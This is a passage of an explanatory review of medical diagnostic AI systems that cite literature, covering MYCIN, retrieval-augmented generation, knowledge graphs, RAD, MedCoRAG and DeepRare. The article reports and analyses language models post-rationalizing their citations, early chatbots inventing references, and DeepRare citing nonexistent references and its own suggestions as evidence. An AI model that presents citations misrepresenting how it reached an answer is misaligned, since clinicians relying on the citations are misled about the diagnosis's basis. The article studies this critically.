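# Neural Diagnostic Systems That Cite the Medical Literature: How the Links Work and How Far the Sources Determine the Diagnosis

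## How a diagnosis can be linked to publications, and what the link can show

A literature-citing diagnostic system is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory values or images, proposes one or more diseases, and shows the clinician publications relevant to each. Most such systems now combine a neural network with an external store of medical knowledge. The neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns as a very large number of numerical weights. The external store is a searchable collection of papers or a database of single facts. On screen, the result looks like a page of a review article, with a diagnosis, some reasons and a list of references.

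A neural network may reach a diagnosis from its weights alone, and the system may then find a paper that fits. The reader sees the same diagnosis and citation as if the network had used the paper. Readers may therefore assume that it did, as they usually do with the references in a review article. The difference matters if a journal retracts the paper, because a diagnosis based on it should then change, but one that came from the weights will not.

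### Programs that display the rules they ran

This worry hardly arose with the early medical expert systems, because they displayed the same material they had computed with. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections such as meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules from human experts, each with a certainty factor, a number indicating how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

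*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN displays its Rule 037: if the organism is a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The physician can then type HOW and the number of a premise. For the premise about oxygen, MYCIN names the earlier rule that established it. For the gram stain, it reports that the physician supplied the result in answer to question 11.

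MYCIN could answer because it kept a record, called the history tree, of each goal in the consultation, each rule it tried for that goal, and whether the rule succeeded. This explanation facility grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a command that showed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group saw that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital first released in 1986, scores each finding the physician enters by its importance and by how strongly it supports each disease in the knowledge base. It then ranks the diseases by those scores and presents the supporting evidence for each.

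Some of MYCIN's rules included references. One rule adds chloramphenicol to ampicillin for meningitis from *Haemophilus influenzae* when the laboratory has not yet reported whether the strain responds to ampicillin. The rule's entry names its author and gives a short justification about resistant strains, with three journal articles from 1974 and 1975. A physician could see from the history tree that the rule had contributed to the recommendation, and from the entry which articles the rule's author had offered as grounds for the rule.

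Clancey, however, points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the expert system MYCIN could display a rule but could not justify it. For example, one rule bars tetracycline for children under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug deposits in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. A rule trace therefore shows reliably what produced the answer, but establishing that the rule is medically sound takes other evidence.

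### Why a network's weights carry no references

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output across the training set and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Diagnostic systems use two types of network. A neural classifier takes patient data and scores each disease on a fixed list. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text and can write a diagnosis and the reasons for it in prose.

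Parametric memory is what a network retains in its weights from training, as opposed to what it is given when it answers. An LLM can state from parametric memory that a dislocated lens is a sign of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. But each weight is the sum of tiny adjustments from a vast number of training texts, with no record of which text changed it, so the statement cannot be traced back to a textbook chapter. If a user asks such a model for references, it generates them the same way it generates any other text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

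The obvious remedy is to connect the network to an outside store, though it is hard to say who first proposed this for medical explanation. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) made an early, clear case for it in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*. Medicine already had a large knowledge graph of its terms, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), and they saw combining knowledge-based and neural methods as the only way to give clinicians reasons they could verify. They did not claim to be first, and cited attempts from 2015 to adjust a network's internal word representations using knowledge bases. They also raised a problem that has persisted in the field. Discussing a proposal to train a second network to write explanations for a first, they noted that nothing guarantees that the second network's reasons correlate with those the first used. Likewise, when a search engine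 finds papers to go with a classifier's output, nothing guarantees that those papers correlate with the classifier's reasons.

### Searching a collection of papers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document collection for passages related to a question and giving them to an LLM before it answers. The system prepares the collection once. It cuts the papers into short passages, and an embedding model, itself a neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores each vector with its passage and an identifier for the paper, such as the PMID, the number of the paper's record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

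When a case arrives, the same embedding model turns the query into a vector q, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors d lie closest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The system sorts the passages by this value, numbers the top few, and copies their text into the LLM's prompt. The LLM then writes its answer.

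Older keyword methods rank passages without vectors. The best known, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Many systems use several methods in sequence. Wallat and colleagues, for instance, split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and put the page title in front of each. They took the 30 chunks that BM25 scored highest, reordered them with a neural ranker, and gave the top five to the model.

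The search method affects which documents the LLM gets to read. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested how often a keyword method, BM25, and a vector method picked the right document from about twenty, using the question and its correct answer as the query. When the document contained the answer word for word, BM25 found it 98.5% of the time and the vector method 99.4%. On yes-or-no questions, BM25 dropped to 68.3%, while the vector method found every document. On questions about news articles that needed several documents, the vector method had no such advantage, at 68.0% against 70.8% for BM25. Keyword search would have similar trouble matching a clinical note that mentions a heart attack to a paper that uses only the term "myocardial infarction".

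Similarity measures how close two texts are in topic, not whether they agree, so a passage reporting that a drug does not cause a rash scores as very similar to the question of whether it does. The results depend just as much on the query. A search on a patient's symptoms can turn up a disease nobody had considered, whereas a search on "sarcoidosis" will return papers about sarcoidosis whether or not the patient has it.

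### Querying a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between nodes (diseases, symptoms, genes, drugs). For example, a link labelled "has symptom" might connect "Marfan syndrome" to "dislocated lens". Clancey described MYCIN's rules as links without labels, because the program could not record whether one finding was a cause, a part or a subtype of another.

The system first matches the words in the patient's record to nodes, so that "lens subluxation" and "ectopia lentis" both map to the same node. UMLS and similar vocabularies exist largely for this step. To find candidate diagnoses, the system can then collect every disease node that has a "has symptom" link to at least one of the patient's findings, and rank the diseases by how many findings they account for, perhaps giving more weight to rare findings. It can also follow several links in a row, from a symptom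 to a disease, then to the gene involved, then to a test for that gene. It either shows the facts it gathers on the screen as a small diagram or adds them to an LLM's prompt as sentences.

Each link may include the PMID of the paper the fact came from, which lets a reader trace the diagnosis directly to that paper. The link's accuracy depends on the person or program that read the paper and wrote the link. A link such as "has symptom" also omits details, such as whether the paper described three patients or three thousand, or whether they were children. A passage of text keeps more of that context, but the LLM must then work out what it means for the case.

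### Three points at which a citation can enter

When a system has both a network and a store, what its citations can mean is limited by whether it finds sources before, during or after answering. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish between citing sources while answering, choosing evidence before answering, and finding sources afterwards.

An LLM that cites as it answers has the retrieved passages in its prompt and generates the prose and the passage numbers together. The passages may therefore have shaped the diagnosis. But the model predicts the citation numbers just as it predicts the rest of the text, and it may have cited a passage because it contains the right words. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and has a document in its prompt stating that it is Berlin. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document, it may have taken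 the answer from there, or it may have produced the answer from parametric memory and then cited a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. Estimates of the share of citations that are post-rationalized range from roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*) to 57% in one of the conditions that Wallat and colleagues tested.

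If the system has the LLM select its evidence before it writes, each sentence of the answer has a passage assigned to it in advance. This ties the text more closely to its sources, but it requires extra calls to the model and takes longer. A citation then identifies a passage that the model had already selected and had in its input when it wrote the sentence. The passage is therefore more likely to have influenced the sentence, but the model's weights still affect what it writes, and a model that already favours one diagnosis may select passages that support it.

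Finding sources after the diagnosis is the easiest method to add to an existing system, and the only one available to a plain neural classifier, which does not take papers as input. A search takes the finished diagnosis and returns publications about it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because a paper retrieved after the diagnosis cannot have helped to produce it. The citation can show only that a publication agrees with the diagnosis. This applies even to an LLM that was given retrieved passages before answering, if the references it displays come from a separate, later search. The exception is a system that feeds the later search results back to the model and lets it revise its diagnosis, because those papers can influence the revised version.

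### Four questions to ask of a cited source

A clinician given a diagnosis and a reference might ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it influenced the output, and whether it is good enough evidence for this patient. Almost any combination of yes and no answers is possible.

Whether a cited paper exists is easiest to check, since anyone can look up its PMID. Retrieval largely prevents invented references, because the identifier comes from the store and the LLM only has to point to it.

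It is harder to check whether a cited passage supports a claim. The usual test is entailment, which means that the claim follows from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call this property citation correctness and note that earlier work often called it "faithfulness", a source of much confusion. Experts can judge it by hand. For large numbers of citations, researchers use a classifier trained to recognise entailment or an LLM as a judge, but Buchmann and Gurevych warn that the accuracy of LLM judges can fall to about 50% in complex cases.

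A paper can establish that Marfan syndrome dislocates the lens, but it doesn't show that a particular patient has the syndrome. That conclusion tends to require combining several facts from the literature with several from the patient's record. In the benchmark of Buchmann and Gurevych, GPT-5.2, the best performer on chained questions, always cited the necessary document when one was enough. When a question required a chain of two to four facts, it cited 87% of the necessary documents, counting only questions it answered correctly. A system can therefore reach a correct conclusion without citing all the evidence for it.

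Whether a source is good enough for the patient is a medical judgment. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, list four criteria: the study's design, how current it is, the population it covered and the authority behind it. A real case report on adults may fully support the sentence that cites it and still be a poor basis for diagnosing an infant. Peng and Feng add that corroboration requires independent evidence, so three reviews that all rely on one small cohort provide about as much support as the cohort alone.

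Peng and Feng ask about existence, support and adequacy, but not about influence. Their framework concerns the public's use of AI health information and has not been tested empirically. The omission makes sense from the reader's side, because a reader can judge the other three by opening the cited paper but cannot tell by reading it whether the model used it.

Researchers disagree about whether influence matters if the other answers are good. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish corroborative attribution, which supplies evidence that a statement is true, from contributive attribution, which estimates what affected the output. They want citations for corroboration, and expect a model to cite a relevant document even if it already had the information in its weights. That seems right for a single checkable fact. Wallat and colleagues answer that documents in fields like medicine are complex and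 hard to check, so readers end up trusting the system's process, and a citation that misrepresents the process leads to unwarranted trust. Their argument is stronger for diagnosis, because the conclusion about a patient usually goes well beyond what any single paper states. Influence also matters for maintenance, because a hospital that updates its document store when guidelines change needs to know whether the diagnoses will change too.

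Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for citation faithfulness. The document must be among those the model retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. Citation correctness does not include the causal condition. Conversely, models sometimes draw on a passage but cite it for a claim it does not contain.

### Measuring influence by taking the source away

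A counterfactual test changes or removes a source and observes whether the output changes. For a diagnosis D, a patient's data x, a set of sources S and one source s among them, the influence of s is the change in the probability of D on its removal:

influence(s) = P(D | x, S) − P(D | x, S without s)

A neural classifier that takes the sources as input outputs a score for D, which can be used as the probability if it matches observed frequencies. For an LLM, a tester can read the probability the model assigns to the disease's name, or run the same case many times and count how often the model gives that name.

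Suppose two patients each receive a diagnosis with one citation, and a specialist confirms that each cited passage fully supports the claim beside it. The first patient has a common disease, and the system gives his diagnosis a probability of 0.82 with the passage and 0.80 without it, an influence of 0.02. The second has a rare disease, and removing the passage lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.30, an influence of 0.55. The two citations are equal on existence and support, but the influence measure shows that the first diagnosis would have been practically the same without its paper, while the second largely depended on its paper. An error in the second paper would therefore cast doubt on that diagnosis.

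A difference as small as 0.02 may not show influence, because any edit to a prompt can slightly change an LLM's output. A careful tester therefore also removes an irrelevant passage of similar length and measures how much the probability changes. Wallat and colleagues suggest a related check, which is to add irrelevant documents. The citations should not change as long as the answer stays the same.

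The measure can miss the influence of sources that overlap. Suppose the prompt for the patient with the rare disease includes two papers that report the same distinctive combination of symptoms. Removing either one might lower the probability only from 0.85 to 0.84, because the other still supplies the information. Tested one at a time, both papers appear to have almost no influence, yet removing both lowers the probability to 0.30. Removing sources in groups as well as singly would detect this, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of sources. Five passages allow 31 possible removals, each of which needs its own run of the model.

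Parametric memory, the information retained in the model's weights, can have the same effect as the second paper, but a tester cannot remove it from the prompt. The model may fall back on this memory when the passage is removed, a possibility Wallat and colleagues allow for when they describe how a faithful system may behave after someone alters a cited document. The man's 0.02 could therefore mean that the model ignored the passage, or that it used the passage while it was there and managed without it afterwards. In either case, the model did not need the paper to reach the diagnosis.

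## A disease classifier with a knowledge graph and text retrieval beside it

A neural classifier computes its scores from patient data alone, so a developer who wants it to cite medical text must supply that text separately. The developer can run a search alongside the classifier and have an LLM write up both results, or feed the text into the classifier so that the text also affects the scores.

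A research prototype from September 2026 runs a text search alongside a classifier for 103 diseases. It takes a series of full blood counts, the routine test that measures haemoglobin, platelets and the different types of white cell, and returns a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the results. An LLM writes the list and cites medical text for it. The LLM draws on the classifier and on a knowledge graph for each disease.

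### Simulated patients

Unlike a knowledge graph of published facts, the prototype's graphs have blood values as nodes, and a link means that two values tended to move together in a given disease. The developers estimated each graph from only five patient profiles. They used the links as coupling strengths in differential equations, so that a change in one value pushes the linked values up or down. They ran the equations from random starting points to produce 30 artificial time courses per disease, or 3,090 in all.

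The five profiles may be artificial too. Duys Montealegre, Fulton and colleagues (2025) describe a very similar repository from the same senior researchers in *Systematic Reconstruction of Disease Networks from Longitudinal Blood Data for Causal Discovery*. It holds 105 profiles that they wrote from medical guidance and research literature, with five blood tests over 28 days for each simulated patient. If the prototype uses this repository, as seems likely, its five profiles for each disease show one simulated patient on five different days.

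In the profile for microcytic anaemia (anaemia with small red cells), haemoglobin rises from 11.8 to 12.7 g/dL over the four weeks, which include two iron infusions. Seven of the 36 pairs of blood values correlate above the strictest threshold, 0.854. Red cell count and haemoglobin correlate at 0.99, as a haematologist would expect. Monocytes, a type of white cell, correlate with average platelet size at 0.952, which is harder to explain medically. The monocyte count is always 0.1 or 0.2, and it happens to be 0.2 on the two days when the platelets are largest. A clinician who asked for the source of the link between monocytes and platelet size would get five columns of a spreadsheet, whereas facts in HEG-TKG, the graph in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), carry PMIDs.

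The prototype's developers trained two classifiers on the simulated time courses. The more accurate one was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along a curve to detect local patterns. Averaged over five training runs, it correctly classified 94.0% of the curves held back for testing. The other, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes a curve one step at a time and reached 85.2%. Random guessing among the 103 diseases would be right about 1% of the time.

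These scores are good, but the problem was easier than real diagnosis because the test curves came from the same equations as the training curves. The 94% is how often the CNN correctly identified which of 103 simulators produced a curve. Hospital patients vary in ways the equations do not cover, and the developers concede that the simulated values do not always move in the direction they would in the real disease.

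### What the LLM receives and what it can cite

The searchable collection describes only 19 blood-count patterns, with text from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Citations therefore lead to clinical guidance rather than research papers. Guidance may be the better source for common diseases, because its writers have already weighed the studies, but a reader who wants the original evidence still has to find those studies.

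The LLM is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The system describes in words which values rose and which fell in the curve that the classifier scored. The LLM receives this summary instead of the curve and compares it with the retrieved descriptions. Its prompt instructs it to ground the differential diagnosis in the retrieved text.

The classifier therefore works from the patient's simulated curves and the LLM from a description in words, so they can disagree where the simulation is medically wrong. Suppose the equations make platelets fall in a disease that really raises them. The CNN has learned this pattern from the training curves and still names the disease. The LLM reads "platelets falling" and finds a better match in the description of another disease.

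### One hundred test cases

The developers ran the whole system on 100 cases. Four outputs did not parse into the required format, which left 96.

| Result | Share | Cases out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Output cited retrieved material | 97.9% | 94 |
| Classifier named the true disease | 91.7% | 88 |
| LLM agreed with the classifier | 75.0% | 72 |
| Output mentioned the true disease | 71.9% | 69 |
| Output met the strict pass mark | 47.9% | 46 |

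The classifier was right 88 times and wrong eight times, but the LLM's text mentioned the true disease only 69 times. The LLM therefore left out the classifier's correct diagnosis in at least 19 cases, and in as many as 27 if it mentioned the true disease in all eight cases that the classifier got wrong. That is between 22% and 31% of the classifier's correct diagnoses. A mention is also a lenient standard, since a differential diagnosis can list several diseases.

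The presence of a citation did not indicate that an output included the patient's disease. Of the 96 outputs, 27 omitted the disease and only two lacked a citation, so at least 25 cited medical text but left out the disease. The high citation rate shows that the LLM followed its instructions.

The developers had another LLM grade each output for diagnostic suitability, grounding in the evidence and clinical plausibility. When the classifier was wrong, diagnostic suitability was 1.02 points lower on average, but grounding differed by only 0.02 points. They draw a similar conclusion from these scores, that an explanation can be just as well grounded when the diagnosis is wrong.

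That conclusion is plausible, but these scores support it only weakly. One group has 88 cases and the other only eight, so a moderate difference in grounding could easily go unnoticed. A single LLM did all the grading, and no clinicians checked it. The 25 outputs that cited text but missed the disease are stronger evidence because they come from simple counts.

### When retrieved text overrules the classifier

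According to the developers, the system failed mainly when retrieved text overrode a correct classifier. Their example is a case of polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain and stiffness in the shoulders and hips, mostly in people over 50. The classifier identified the disease correctly, but the LLM followed the retrieved text.

Polymyalgia rheumatica is hard to identify from a blood count because the mild anaemia and raised platelets it can cause also occur in many other inflammatory conditions. A similarity search always returns the nearest passages, even when none fits, and with 19 patterns for 103 diseases, the nearest passage will often describe something else. The LLM may then receive a diagnosis with no passage to cite for it, a passage that supports a different diagnosis, and an instruction to rely on the passages.

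A larger collection would reduce the number of such mismatches, but a harder problem would remain. If the developers had forced the LLM to repeat the classifier's diagnosis, all 88 correct diagnoses would have survived, but the retrieved text would have had no more influence than papers found after the diagnosis. The text would not have explained the classifier's score either, because the CNN computed the score from the shape of a curve, and a paragraph about polymyalgia rheumatica does not show which part of the curve raised it.

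If the text can overrule the classifier, it can influence the diagnosis, but it can also make it worse. When a classifier is right in 88 of 96 cases, the text can correct at most eight errors but could spoil any of the 88 correct answers. It therefore has to overrule the classifier very selectively to improve accuracy, and here the written outputs lost 19 more true diagnoses than they gained.

The system might at least flag disagreements between the classifier and the LLM for a clinician to settle. If "agreement" means that the LLM named the classifier's disease, the classifier was right in at least 19 of the 24 disagreements, so a clinician who trusted the LLM's cited prose over the classifier's score would usually have been misled. On real patients, the advantage could shift toward the LLM, because the classifier would no longer be scoring the kind of curve it had trained on, while the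 guidance was written about real patients.

The passages also may not have caused all of the losses, since GPT-4o-mini might have chosen a different disease based on its training alone. Testing it with the classifier's answer but no passages would help show whether this happened.

### Putting medical text inside the classifier

The alternative is to make the text part of the computation that produces the score. *Combining External Medical Knowledge for Improving Obstetric Intelligent Diagnosis* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier for Chinese obstetric records that also took in documents from a textbook and a medical encyclopedia. For each patient, it selected up to three of 72 documents and combined them with the record before scoring 59 diagnoses. The documents raised average precision from 0.8789 to 0.8929. Attaching all the documents without selecting among them reduced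 it to 0.8519, lower than with no documents.

*RAD* (Retrieval-Augmented Diagnosis), a 2025 paper by Li, Dai and colleagues at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, presents a more elaborate design. The system is a neural classifier that takes a medical image together with written reports or records and scores each disease on a fixed list. It does not generate text.

In preparation, a retriever trained on biomedical text searches for each disease name in Wikipedia, PubMed articles, about 45,000 clinical practice guidelines, and medical textbooks. It keeps the ten closest documents, and an LLM, Qwen2.5-72B, condenses them into a summary of roughly 500 words that covers symptoms, laboratory tests and imaging findings but not treatment. Li and colleagues call this summary a guideline, though no medical society issued it. They checked all the summaries by hand for factual errors. The LLM needs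 about 34 seconds per disease, and the step runs only once for each dataset.

The summaries enter the classifier in two places. During training, an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training reduces) pulls each patient's data towards the summaries of the diseases the patient has. The network turns the patient's image or text into a vector v, and the summary for disease j into a vector g_j. It measures their match as

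φ_j = (v · g_j) / τ

where τ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss for one patient is

L = −(1/|S|) Σ_j [ (y_j/|P|) φ_j − log(1 + e^φ_j) ]

Here y_j is 1 if the patient has disease j and 0 otherwise. P is the set of summaries for the patient's diseases, and S consists of P and a sample of summaries for diseases the patient does not have. The sample is at most five times the size of P.

For a patient with a single disease, the summary of that disease contributes log(1 + e^−φ) to the sum. A good match of φ = 2 adds 0.13, and a poor match of φ = −2 adds 2.13. For a disease the patient does not have, these two values are swapped. Over thousands of patients, this trains the network to place X-rays and reports of bronchitis near the text about bronchitis and away from the text about heart failure. Dividing by |P| weakens the pull when a patient has several diseases.

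The network uses the summaries again when it computes a score for each disease. A decoder compares the disease's summary with every region of the image and every word of the patient's record. From these comparisons it computes attention weights, which determine how much each region or word contributes to the score. A second decoder does the same with only the disease's name in place of its summary. The training loss includes the errors of both decoders.

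The classifier in the blood-count prototype finishes before the system retrieves any text. In RAD, by contrast, changing the summary changes the attention weights and can change the score, so the text can affect the diagnosis. Measuring how much it does so requires experiments.

### How much the text contributes

Li and colleagues tested RAD on four datasets, covering the chest, eyes, skin and brain. The largest pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and laboratory results for 51,830 patients and covers 53 diseases. RAD's F1 score there was 39.71, against 36.32 for the best of five competing methods. F1 combines precision (the share of positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). On each dataset, RAD's average over seven measures was 2.2 to 3.1 points higher than the second-best method's. For chest diseases with fewer than 100 patients in the data, its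 F1 lead over the previous best was 4.44 points, more than its average gain, which fits the idea that text can supply information missing from a small number of examples.

The problem is still far from solved. RAD got all 53 answers right for only 42.33% of the chest patients, even though it had the radiologist's report, which may name the disease.

The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, give a better idea of what the summaries do. On the chest data, a plain network averaged 53.35 over the seven measures. The average rose to 56.26 with the extra loss alone, 55.91 with the decoders alone, and 57.28 with both. The paper credits the decoders with the larger effect, but by these figures removing the loss lowers the average slightly more than removing the decoders. The gain from the decoders also does not measure the effect of medical knowledge alone, because they replaced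 a simpler output layer and so gave the network a more powerful way to combine images and text as well as the summaries.

Other ablations in *RAD* vary the source of the text. Summaries from Wikipedia alone gave an average of 56.24, PubMed articles alone 55.96, and clinical guidelines alone 56.70, against 57.28 for all four sources together. Dropping one source at random for each disease gave 57.09. Research papers contributed least. Li and colleagues explain that the criteria for well-established diseases are a matter of consensus, so the newest research adds little.

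They present this stability as a strength, and it is one for accuracy, but it makes a diagnosis harder to trace to a publication. The network does nearly as well on Wikipedia as on PubMed, guidelines and textbooks combined, so it does not depend much on any one of them. The sources overlap, and each can replace the others. However, these figures are averages over thousands of patients, with a separate network trained for each set of summaries, and an individual diagnosis could depend much more on a single source.

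A more direct test would give the network the wrong summary without retraining it, for instance by swapping the texts for pneumonia and heart failure, and measure how much the scores change. If they hardly change, the summaries at that stage are little more than labels for the diseases.

### Attention as evidence of influence

Li and colleagues claim their measurements show that the injected knowledge drives RAD's decisions. Their main measure for text is guideline recall. To compute it, they take the laboratory tests that a disease's summary mentions, such as the liver enzyme ALT, and find those tests in the patient's record. A test counts as attended if the decoder's average attention weight on the matching words exceeds a threshold. Guideline recall is the share of matching tests that are attended.

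It rose from 24.76% without RAD to 65.62% with it. For ALT, it rose from 6.81% to 57.96%. For images, the researchers compared the regions with the highest attention against boxes that experts had drawn around abnormalities, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The average over patients rose from 17.78% to 22.04%, which is still a small overlap.

These results show that the network gives more weight to the findings that the summaries list. But part of this result is almost inevitable, because the decoder uses the summary to assign attention, so words that also appear in the summary are likely to receive more of it. Attention to a word also does not establish that the word affected the diagnosis. The network could give a high weight to "ALT" and produce the same score whether the value was normal or very high. Changing the ALT value in the record would show whether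 it affects the score, and deleting the sentence about ALT from the summary would show whether the text had directed the network's attention to it.

### One text per disease, or one per patient

RAD retrieves knowledge for each disease, using the disease's name as the query, before it processes any patient. All 51,830 chest patients share the same 53 summaries, so if RAD displayed references, everyone diagnosed with bronchitis would get the same ten documents.

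Those documents could support a general claim. RAD's summary for bronchitis defines the chronic form as a productive cough that lasts at least three months in two consecutive years. A reference could confirm that definition, but not that this patient coughed for three months. The patient-specific part of the diagnosis is the match between the patient's record and the summary, which the network represents only as numbers.

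Even the general claim is hard to trace. The bronchitis summary that Li and colleagues print has no references, so a reader cannot tell which of the ten documents supplied the three-month criterion. Storing a source for each sentence would easily fix this. But the extra loss has already used the text to shape how the network represents every X-ray and report, and replacing a summary after training does not change the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that new medical guidelines would call for an updated collection and further training. A hospital that learned of a retracted paper would have to do the same, then compare the diagnoses before and after to find out whether the paper had affected them.

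Searching separately for each patient avoids some of these problems. *MedCoRAG* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) does this for 13 liver diseases, with an LLM in place of the classifier. The LLM first proposes up to four diagnoses. For each one, the system searches 38 clinical guidelines with a query that combines the disease's name with the patient's abnormal findings, and looks in the UMLS graph for paths of up to three links between a finding and the disease. A citation can therefore address this patient's combination of findings. However, a disease that the LLM did not propose gets no evidence of its own in this first search.

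The retrieved material affects the results. MedCoRAG had an F1 of 79.12, which fell to 73.43 without the guidelines, 73.81 without the graph and 67.86 without either. Part of the drop may have occurred because the developers had trained the LLM on worked examples that included such evidence, so prompts without it differed from those examples.

The showcase example in the MedCoRAG paper is a 48-year-old woman with jaundice, itching and a raised level of the antibody IgM. MedCoRAG retrieves a passage from a European guideline that links persistent cholestasis (impaired bile flow) and isolated IgM elevation in middle-aged women to primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease of the bile ducts. It then diagnoses her with that disease. The passage fits her closely, but over the whole test set only 20.83% of MedCoRAG's diagnoses of primary biliary cholangitis were correct.

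## DeepRare: a rare-disease system that searches the literature as it diagnoses

DeepRare, a diagnostic system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xinhua Hospital, searches twice, first on the patient's symptoms and then on the diseases it has tentatively listed. It searches on symptoms because a search on a disease's name can only find evidence about diseases already under consideration. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's design and testing, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

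Literature search is an obvious aid to diagnosing rare diseases. Each affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people, but there are more than 7,000 of them, and researchers describe about 260 to 280 new ones every year. A doctor may never have seen a patient's disease before, and an LLM's training may have ended before anyone described it.

DeepRare is an agentic system, meaning an LLM works through a task in several steps and uses other programs to do so. The LLM that controls the process, called the host, was DeepSeek-V3 for the main results. Zhao and colleagues used it without further training, whereas Deep-DxSearch, a later system by some of the same researchers, trains its LLM to search.

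### One newborn's case

Zhao and colleagues report the case of a baby who died soon after birth. The recorded findings were high blood ammonia, brain swelling, weak muscle tone, apathy and difficulty feeding. The baby had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency, an inherited defect in the urea cycle, the series of reactions that turns ammonia into urea. DeepRare missed the diagnosis, but the references in its answer show much of what it had collected.

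The system first needs the symptoms as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. The baby's record already consisted of such terms, but if a doctor enters ordinary notes, an LLM extracts and rewords the symptoms, and an embedding model finds the nearest HPO term for each. The system discards any symptom whose best match has a cosine similarity below 0.8. Physicians checked this step on about 370 records and rated 13.1% of the results incorrect, compared with 58.4% when DeepSeek-V3 extracted the terms directly. One error turned "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" into "hypoglycemia; seizures", losing the recurrence. The host also receives the original notes, which can make up for some of these losses.

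DeepRare then uses the list of terms to search the literature. It takes the top five pages from a web search engine and also draws on PubMed, Wikipedia, and two catalogues of rare and genetic diseases, Orphanet and OMIM. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, condenses each page into a paragraph and discards pages unrelated to medicine. The host therefore works from summaries, and a page can pass the filter without being relevant to the patient. The baby's references include an article on temporary high ammonia in newborns and a textbook chapter on infants with weak muscle tone, both of which probably came from this search.

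At the same stage, DeepRare looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, 49,685 of them from published literature. It compares lists of HPO terms by their embeddings, keeps the 50 nearest cases, and reorders them with a second network trained on PubMed searches. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each of these cases is likely to involve the same disease as the patient's. The baby's matches had propionic acidemia, maple syrup urine disease and methylmalonic acidemia, all other inherited disorders of metabolism.

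Two existing diagnostic programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, each contribute up to five suggestions. DeepRare also has an LLM name five diseases from the symptoms alone. For the baby, the LLM suggested ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a defect in the next enzyme of the urea cycle. The host combines all this material into a tentative list of five diseases, with reasons and references.

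### A second search, on the diseases already listed

DeepRare then matches each disease on the list to its standard name in Orphanet or OMIM and searches for documents about it. The host compares each disease with the patient's symptoms, the similar cases and the new documents, and labels it correct or incorrect. If the host rejects every disease, the process starts again with more pages per search. Otherwise, the host writes a final ranked list with reasons and references.

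This second search retrieves references for a hypothesis the host has already formed. But the host receives the pages before it gives its final answer, and it may reject the disease if a page describes a feature the patient lacks.

However, the prompts weaken this connection. In the review step, the host must give its verdict first and then extract the evidence "that supports your conclusion". Because an LLM generates text in order, the verdict is fixed before the host writes down any evidence. The documents were in the prompt and may still have shaped the verdict, but the host selects its references to agree with that verdict. For the final answer, the host receives its own earlier answers and reviews instead of the retrieved pages, and the prompt encourages it to cite as many sources as it can. A paper may therefore appear in the list because of that instruction.

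DeepRare's final list for the baby put OTC deficiency first and left out CPS1 deficiency. The system cited three sources for OTC deficiency: the article on temporary high ammonia, the LLM's own earlier suggestion of that diagnosis, and the similar patient with propionic acidemia. Only two of the 11 entries in the reference list are publications. Four point to similar cases, two to PhenoBrain, and three to suggestions from the LLM. The text also cites references 12 to 15, which do not exist.

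Citing an LLM's suggestion as support for the same suggestion adds no evidence. But this reference may be the most accurate of the three about where the diagnosis came from, because the LLM had suggested OTC deficiency when answering without any documents. Zhao and colleagues comment that doctors often tell the two deficiencies apart by measuring orotic acid in the urine. The record had no such test, and more papers would not have supplied the result.

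Before displaying references, DeepRare checks that each web address is correctly formatted and that a server responds with a success or redirection code. This removes dead links but does not check what the page contains.

### How often the first diagnosis is right

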